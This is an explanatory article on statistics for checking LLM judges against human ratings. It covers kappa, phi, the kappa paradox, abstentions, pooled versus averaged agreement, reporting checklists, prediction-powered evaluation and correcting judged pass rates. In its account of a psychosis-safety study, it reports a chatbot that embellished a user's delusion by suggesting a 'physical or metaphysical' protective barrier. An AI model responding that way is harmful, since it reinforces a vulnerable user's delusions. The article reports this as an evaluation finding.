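| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Phi | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kappa | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| F1 for "met" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision: share of the judge's "met" marks that the human shares | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recall: share of the human's "met" marks that the judge shares | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Swapping b and c leaves the first four figures unchanged, so only precision and recall reveal which kind of judge this is.

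LLM judges can be too lenient or too strict. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, checked its judge on 200 criteria. Kappa was 0.69 between the judge and one human reviewer, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.82 between the two reviewers. Most of the judge's errors came from accepting criteria that people rejected. The paper describes slight leniency as preferable in a benchmark that ranks models, but this is only true if the judge is about equally lenient towards all of them. The three judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were too strict. When experts found that a criterion was violated, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were less likely than the experts to accept a criterion as satisfied, probably because they treated partial fulfilment differently.

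### What the gap between phi and kappa measures

Cohen's kappa has the same numerator as phi. With X = (a + b)(b + d) and Y = (a + c)(c + d),

phi = (ad − bc) / √(XY)

kappa = (ad − bc) / ((X + Y)/2)

Phi divides by the geometric mean of X and Y, and kappa divides by their ordinary average. The average is larger unless X and Y are equal, which happens only when the judge and the human mark the same number of criteria as met. In the table, X is 3,600 and Y is 1,600, so the geometric mean is 2,400 and the average is 2,600.

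A gap between phi and kappa shows that the judge marks criteria as met more often or less often than people do, but not which. The gap is also rather insensitive to this difference. If the human accepts 60% of criteria and the judge 50%, kappa is still 98% of phi. Reporting the two percentages would be more informative.

This mismatch also limits phi. A judge that accepts 40 criteria when the human accepts 60 must disagree on at least 20, and the strict judge disagrees on exactly 20. Its phi of 0.667 is the highest possible with those totals. A mediocre phi can therefore come from a judge that recognises good work well but is too strict or too lenient.

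This matters in a task that WMT added to its translation contest in 2026. Contestants label each translated segment as error-free or not, so that users can publish the error-free ones without a human check. In the human ratings, a segment counts as error-free if it scores at least 85 out of 100 and the annotator marked no errors in it. The organisers rank entries by the Matthews coefficient.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe one entry that has GPT-5.4 score each segment and then applies a cut-off. While developing it, they compared two judges that separated good translations from bad ones about equally well across all possible cut-offs. The first had a slightly higher Matthews coefficient at its best cut-off, but the second stayed close to its best over a much wider range of cut-offs. They preferred the second because the contest's human rating method was new and nobody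 could know the right cut-off in advance.

The Matthews coefficient does not show whether an entry is safe to use for publishing. The strict and lenient judges in the earlier table would tie in this contest, although the strict judge never passes a flawed translation and a third of the translations the lenient judge passes are flawed. The organisers list precision and recall as secondary measures.

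### When one answer is rare

WMT chose the Matthews coefficient because it expected one label to be much more common than the other. One of the contest's baselines labels every segment as flawed. Its accuracy could be high, but its Matthews coefficient is undefined because it never uses the other label, which makes the denominator zero.

Correcting for chance creates a different problem. In each row below, the judge and the human disagree on 10 of 100 criteria, five in each direction.

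| Unmet according to each | Unmet according to both | Accuracy | Phi and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 15 | 90% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When nearly all criteria are met, two raters who mark independently will agree on most of them by chance, which leaves little room to do better. In the last row, chance agreement is 90.5%.

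The low value may be fair, because the judge in the last row found none of the five unmet criteria and is useless to anyone looking for them. But a value based on five cases is very unstable. If the judge had marked five criteria as unmet and been right about two of them, accuracy would be 94% and kappa 0.37.

*SCICONVBENCH*, for example, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments with people's on 80 validation cases. Agreement was 87.5% on whether the conversation ended in a correct resolution and 83.8% on a criterion called memory consistency, but the kappas were 0.64 and 0.20. These figures imply chance agreement of about 65% for the first criterion and 80% for the second. The interval for the lower kappa runs from 0 to 0.46.

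Graded ratings can behave the same way. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal issues from court decisions, one set of ratings had a weighted kappa of −0.11 even though 78.6% of them matched exactly and the rest were one point apart. There were only 28 issues, and most had the same rating.

In some safety tests almost every answer is "no", so judges can agree often and still have a low kappa. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Raw agreement helps to identify such cases, but it can't show whether a judge finds the rare dangerous reply, which is usually the purpose of the test.

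### When the judge may answer "cannot assess"

Some rubrics let a judge abstain when an answer doesn't contain enough information to assess a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 verdicts.

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are three common ways to compute kappa from such a table, and each answers a different question.

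| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Question | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the criterion if either abstains | Do they agree when both commit themselves? | 0.714 | 0.417 |
| Recode as unmet | Do they agree on which criteria an answer has shown to be met? | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep as a third answer | Do they agree on all three answers, including when to abstain? | 0.600 | 0.370 |

(The paper prints the first kappa as 0.416.) The differences are small here but can be much larger. If the judge had abstained on the ten criteria that it accepted and the human rejected, kappa would rise to 0.667 with exclusion and 0.588 with recoding, even though the judge would have given no more correct verdicts. With three answers, kappa would be 0.394, hardly more than before.

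Exclusion has the same weakness as WMT's 2013 formula, because a judge can raise its score by abstaining on difficult criteria. Recoding even counts the ten abstentions as correct, since the human had marked those criteria as unmet. Still, a judge that abstains is better than one that makes mistakes if a person then checks the abstentions. To decide whether the extra checking is worthwhile, a developer needs to know how often the judge gives a verdict and how accurate those verdicts are. In this example, the judge would abstain on 30 criteria instead of 20.

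Recoding a verdict as "unmet" also affects the answer's score. The answer loses points on a desirable criterion but avoids a penalty on an undesirable one, such as "gives dangerous advice". The software presented in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) therefore lets users skip the affected criteria, count them as failed or give partial credit.

When a rubric allows a third answer, the correlation coefficients are no longer equal. If "cannot assess" counts as halfway between unmet and met, the table above has a Pearson correlation of 0.367, a Spearman correlation of 0.370 and a tau-b of 0.346. Counting it as halfway is a choice, because a judge that lacks information has not found the criterion half met.

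"Partly met" does belong between "met" and "not met", but it makes agreement harder to reach. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of AI research reports, agreement between judges and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57 when they could also give partial credit. These figures are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. But part of the drop comes from having more possible answers. When the answers are equally common, random guessing gets a macro F1 of 0.50 with two answers and 0.33 with three.

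### Pooling the criteria or averaging over them

A rubric usually has several criteria, so researchers can pool all the verdicts and compute one kappa or compute a kappa for each criterion and average them. In an invented example, a judge marks 100 answers on two criteria, and people find that 90 meet the first and 10 meet the second.

| | Met: both | Met: human only | Met: judge only | Unmet: both | Kappa |
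|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Criterion 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| Pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.64 |

On each criterion, the judge does no better than chance at telling which answers meet it, and the average of the two kappas is 0. Its verdicts reflect only that most answers meet the first criterion and few meet the second, but that is enough for a kappa of 0.64 when the criteria are pooled. In the same way, pooling helped the translation metric that scored source texts without seeing the translations.

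Averaging has drawbacks too. It gives a criterion with three unmet cases as much weight as one with 50, although kappa is far less certain for the first. If people mark every answer as meeting a criterion, phi is undefined for that criterion, and dropping it changes what the average covers. The word "macro" can mean an average over either the criteria or the two verdicts, so *Agreement Without Alignment* specifies that its macro F1 averages over the verdicts and not over the 34 criteria.

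Researchers can also reduce each answer to a single pass or fail before comparing. This can make the judge look much worse. If an answer must meet all ten criteria to pass, and the judge marks each one correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, it will pass only about 60% of the answers that meet all ten.

An overall kappa can hide large differences between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models, deciding by majority vote, could assess chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two people and the models marked 64 replies on seven yes/no criteria, which makes 448 verdicts. The models' overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, not far below the 0.80 between the two people. By criterion, the models' kappa ranged from 0.97 for whether a reply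 fails to suggest professional help to 0.34 for whether it embellishes the user's delusion.

Reese and colleagues think the second criterion may be too abstract. If few replies embellish a delusion, the kappa paradox could also be lowering the figure. Either way, the models agreed least with people on a failure that the paper singles out as dangerous. In its main example, a user claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack by hostile forces, and a chatbot suggested creating a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", depending on the nature of the user's powers.

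## What a report must state for two figures to be comparable

Reese and colleagues published a kappa for each criterion in the psychosis study. Without those figures, readers would not know that the judges were weak on embellished delusions. Many papers give one overall figure and leave out the details needed to compare it with another. Rao and Callison-Burch examined how 24 papers on LLM judges and similar evaluators report their results, and drew up an eleven-point checklist.

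### The audit of 24 papers

For each paper, they recorded the type of verdict the evaluator gives and the statistics reported. They classed eleven papers as using graded scores, seven as using comparisons between two answers, and three as using yes/no verdicts. Two more papers are about panels of models, and they classed JUDGE-BENCH as mostly categorical.

The statistics a paper reports mostly depend on the kind of verdict its judge gives. Papers with graded scores tend to report several correlations. FLASK, for example, scores separate skills from 1 to 5 and reports Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations. Papers whose judges compare two answers report accuracy, agreement or win rates.

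Papers most often leave out how they treat ties, refusals, unreadable replies and "cannot assess" verdicts. Some exclude them and some count them as one of the ordinary labels, but hardly any present this as a deliberate choice. The MT-bench paper is an exception, since it reports agreement both with and without ties.

The audit doesn't show how common each omission is, because its published table describes each paper in a line or two and has no column for sample size, intervals or the version of tau.

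### The eleven points

In condensed form, the checklist asks researchers to:

1. Name the scale: yes/no, a choice between two answers, ordered grades, continuous scores, or categories that include "cannot assess".
2. Give only one of Pearson, Spearman, tau, phi and the Matthews coefficient for yes/no verdicts.
3. Give accuracy together with kappa.
4. Print the full table of verdicts, or at least precision and recall.
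5. List any criterion on which the judge or the people always gave the same answer, with its counts, instead of dropping it or scoring it as zero.
6. Say next to every figure how the study treats ties, abstentions and unreadable replies.
7. Report how often each of these occurs.
8. Give the share of items that remain if the study excludes abstentions, and check whether the judge abstains more on hard items.
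9. State how heavily each kind of disagreement counts when there are three or more categories.
10. Say whether the figure pools all verdicts, averages over criteria or uses one verdict per answer.
11. Give one measure of agreement among the judges for a panel, and a table of verdicts for each judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch point out that reporting all this requires nothing extra, because a validation already produces the counts. That also explains the list's omissions. It leaves out how many systems the study compared and how far apart they were, although AlpacaEval's agreement with people fell from 93% of all pairs to 60% of close ones. It leaves out intervals, although the paper recommends a bootstrap elsewhere. It also leaves out how well people agree with each other, and Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that they assume reliable human labels. For graded scores, a report also needs to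 name the version of tau and the grouping.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a shorter list for judged pass rates, which does include intervals. The list also includes what sources of uncertainty the intervals reflect, because these can be the choice of test items, the choice of human-labelled items, repeated runs of the judge, or several of these.

### A fuller report: SteuerLLM

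*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) supplies most of what the checklist lacks. Its benchmark consists of 115 questions from German university tax law exams. Experts split each reference solution into statements worth between 0.5 and 13 points, and GPT-4o determines how many of those points an answer earns. To validate GPT-4o, three people with a background in tax law graded a sample of statements in answers from four models. All three graded the same 20 statements, and only one of them graded each remaining statement.

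The study gives the formula for tau-b, converts every score to a percentage of the available points, and draws 10,000 bootstrap samples for each interval.

| Answers by | Statements | Tau-b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 59 | 0.718 | 0.599 to 0.820 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 0.756 | 0.460 to 0.954 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 0.730 | 0.380 to 0.957 |
| SteuerLLM | 15 | 0.740 | 0.455 to 0.935 |
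| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 0.732 | 0.460 to 0.900 |

Wind and colleagues take the similar tau values for the four models as a sign that GPT-4o favours none of them. But the intervals are too wide to show that the true values are similar, and a model's tau would not change if GPT-4o added the same bonus to the score of every answer from that model. The average gap between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores for each model would reveal such a bonus.

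The graders gave identical scores on only 3 of the 20 shared statements, and their intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters' scores match, was low, at 0.367. With that reliability, a judge that made no mistakes should reach a tau of roughly 0.41 against one grader and 0.59 against the average of three, so GPT-4o's pooled tau of 0.718 is surprisingly high. Several things could explain the discrepancy. The shared statements may have been harder to grade than the rest, 20 statements give only a rough estimate of reliability, and the intraclass correlation also falls when one grader is stricter than another. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because the study reports both the intraclass correlation and tau.

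Some details are still missing or unclear. According to the methods section, the team also computed tau-b between pairs of graders, but the results table gives Spearman correlations (0.70, 0.37 and 0.23). The table lists 101 statements, but its counts for the four models add up to 63, and the team excluded four of those. The team deliberately chose many statements for which GPT-4o had given partial credit, so the tau describes borderline cases better than the benchmark as a whole.

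### Shared scores

Readers who have the underlying scores don't have to rely on the details in a report. Translation researchers share theirs through mt-metrics-eval, a toolkit that contains the human ratings from the WMT contests and every metric's scores for the same translations. Anyone who proposes a new statistic can compute it for dozens of metrics without rerunning them or paying raters.

Gao and colleagues did this in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* for six datasets with 25 to 35 metrics each. With all the scores side by side, they also found that three pairs of metrics had produced identical output in the 2024 Czech–Ukrainian data, and they left them out.

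Two studies can use the same data and still compare different sets of metrics. Gao and colleagues otherwise used all the metrics in the toolkit, so their set differs from the one in the official contests, and a metric that ranks tenth in one set may rank seventh in another.

### A model report

A report that covers these points can be short. Here is one for an invented study that validates a judge of news summaries.

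| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing between versions of a summariser |
| Judge | Model and version; full prompt in the appendix; one rating per summary; 3 of 720 replies unreadable and rerun |
| Dimension and scale | Factual consistency from 1 to 5, with the same definition for people and judge |
| Sample | 12 systems, with average human scores from 2.8 to 4.5; 60 articles picked at random |
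| Human score | Average of three editors |
| Pairs of summaries of the same article | 1,750 concordant, 510 discordant, 310 tied by people only, 990 tied by the judge only, 400 tied by both |
| Item-level tau-b, from these counts | 0.43 (0.37 to 0.48) |
| Human agreement, same method | Two editors: 0.40 on average; judge and one editor: 0.37 |
| System-level tau-b | 0.79 (0.54 to 0.91); 59 of 66 pairs in the human order |
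| Systems within 0.2 points by the judge's scores | 8 of 13 pairs in the human order |
| Intervals | 10,000 bootstrap samples of systems and articles |
| Data | All scores online |

The five counts of pairs are especially useful because readers can calculate the other statistics from them. For the same ratings, tau-a is 0.31, while WMT's formulas give 0.08 (2010), 0.55 (2013) and 0.38 (2014). Uncalibrated tie-aware accuracy is 54%. A team that has published only one of these statistics for its own judge can calculate the same one from the counts and compare the two.

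The row on human agreement shows that the judge agrees with a single editor almost as well as another editor does, so much of the gap between 0.43 and 1 comes from disagreement among the editors. The row on close systems shows that a lead of 0.1 points is too small for a developer to rely on.

### How much human labelling a judge saves

Even a complete report of agreement does not show how useful the judge is to a developer in practice. Gao and colleagues propose to measure this by how many human ratings the judge saves. In their method, which they call prediction-powered evaluation, people still rate some outputs, and the judge's scores are used only to make the result more precise.

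To compare systems A and B:

1. People score both systems' outputs on a random sample of L texts. H is A's average lead.
2. The judge scores the same outputs, and J_rated is A's average lead by its scores.
3. The judge also scores both systems on U further texts that nobody has rated, which gives J_new.
4. The estimated lead is H + λ(J_new − J_rated), where the program picks the multiplier λ that makes the estimate most precise.

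Suppose human raters put A ahead by 2.0 points on 100 texts. The judge puts A ahead by 3.0 points on the same texts, but by only 2.4 on 1,000 others. The 100 texts probably overstate A's lead, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate drops to 2.0 + 0.5 × (2.4 − 3.0) = 1.7. If the judge always overrates A by half a point, that error is in both of its averages and cancels out.

An LLM judge's scores alone don't guarantee that a 95% interval will contain the true difference 95% of the time. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge for translation, the intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals, which combine the same scores with human ratings, contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

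The share of human ratings that the judge saves is

saving = r² × U/(L + U)

where r is the Pearson correlation, across texts, between A's lead by the human scores and A's lead by the judge's scores. With many unrated texts, the saving is close to r². A correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.8 saves 64%.

The saving depends on Pearson's correlation because the method adjusts one average by a multiple of another. It can remove only the share of the variation that a straight line explains, which is r². Tau ignores the size of the differences, which affects the saving. Suppose the five scores in the first section's table were score differences on five texts. The noisy judge, with a tau of 0.60 and a Pearson correlation of 0.96, would save 92% of the ratings. The curved judge would save 71% because its Pearson correlation is only 0.84, even though its tau is 1.00.

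Gao and colleagues averaged r² over all pairs of systems in each dataset and ranked the metrics by that average. The ranks in brackets are out of 31 metrics for English–German and 34 for English–Chinese.

| Dataset | Metric | System-level tau-b | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX XL | 0.582 (8) | 15.5% (1) |
| | COMET-20 | 0.670 (1) | 9.1% (10) |
| | YiSi-1 | 0.626 (2) | 3.8% (18) |
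| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.867 (2) | 18.6% (1) |
| | GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge | 0.848 (5) | 9.0% (17) |

COMET-20 ranks the German systems most accurately, but nine other metrics save more. Random errors on single translations barely affect a ranking of whole systems, but they lower the correlation between differences on single texts. Ranking the metrics by saving therefore gives an order similar to rankings by item-level statistics, especially Pairwise Difference Pearson.

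In five of the six datasets, the best metric reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 9% to 19%, so a team that needs 100 ratings without a metric would still need more than 80 with one. The data are from 2022 to 2024, and the best judges of 2026 may save more because they score single translations far better.

The saving in human ratings should not replace tau as a measure of agreement. The saving depends on the square of r, which discards the sign, so a metric that reverses the human order can still save ratings. If a developer intends to rank systems by the judge alone, system-level agreement is the relevant figure.

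The method also requires the rated texts to be a random sample from the same source as the unrated ones, and it becomes unreliable when few texts are rated. In simulations with 20 rated texts, the standard test wrongly indicated a difference in up to 12% of cases instead of 5%. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that avoids this but assumes the differences are spread symmetrically around their average. They tested the method only on translation and did not account for disagreement among raters.

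### Correcting a judged pass rate

Many studies use a judge to report what share of a model's answers is correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues argue in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that this figure needs correcting for the judge's errors. They apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes

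judged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 70% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.5/0.7 = 0.714. As a check, if 714 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 643 of the good answers and 57 of the 286 bad ones, for a total of 700, or 70%.

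The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the same judge passed 30% of the answers, the corrected rate would be 14%. Correction also makes pass rates from different judges comparable. On the same set of answers, where the first judge passes 70%, a stricter judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95 would pass 51%, and the formula corrects both rates to 71.4%.

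Researchers estimate the two error rates by having people label some of the answers that the judge has marked, which adds uncertainty. With 1,000 judged answers and human labels for 100 good and 100 bad answers, the interval extends about 8 percentage points on either side of 0.714. If researchers ignored the judge's errors, the interval would extend 3 points on either side of 0.70.

In Lee and colleagues' example, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate is exactly zero and the interval is cut off below zero. For the same judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) and a true rate of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 18 points wide with 200 labels. Narrowing it to 10 points would take more than 600 labels.

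With that many labels, a team could estimate the pass rate from human labels alone. In the worked example, 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers would give an interval of ±6 points, narrower than the interval from the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to improve on human labels alone, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though noise in the votes probably made the judges look worse than they were. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

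The correction assumes that human labels are correct and that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers as on the new ones. Unlike basic prediction-powered estimates, it does not require both sets to have the same share of good answers. If the error rates are stable, a team can label one set of answers and reuse it for every model it tests, which would greatly reduce the labelling needed.

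### When one set of labels serves two models

Fiedler tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged the biology answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
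| Corrected, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The uncorrected judge favored the wrong model, and the correction made the error much larger. When the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers, the correction divides the raw gap by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38, the J for Qwen's answers, gives about −33. But J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, hardly better than guessing, so the judge's error rates differed greatly between the two models. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to use. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was about three times too large.

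Biology was a severe case with a very poor judge. In mathematics the judge was better, and the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant. The two models were practically equal there, but the correction with shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with intervals. This removes much of the saving in labeling, because researchers need labels for both models to find out whether labels for one would have been enough. Once a judge has proved stable on a group of models, researchers can reuse the labels in later tests of those models.

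### Costs and objections

Naming the version of tau or counting ties takes a few minutes, but other items in a full report take much more work. Having three editors rate each summary instead of one would raise the invented study's total from 720 ratings to 2,160. A team that can collect only a fixed number of ratings might prefer to have one editor rate three times as many articles, especially if it only wants to rank systems. Having several people rate a small shared part of the sample requires fewer ratings, but 20 shared statements, as in SteuerLLM, are too few to settle much.

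Publishing everything also carries a risk, because developers can train their models on a public benchmark. Wind and colleagues have so far kept their grading prompts private for this reason and run the grader as an online service. Other teams can have a new model graded, but they cannot rerun the grader themselves or see exactly how it works.

Reporting more figures also gives researchers more to choose from. The invented study could put 0.79, 0.55 or 0.43 in its abstract, and each would be correct. Fiedler warns against picking the estimate that looks best. Researchers can guard against this by naming the main statistic before they see the results, as Han and Kim did when they preregistered a prediction for their judges' median tau.
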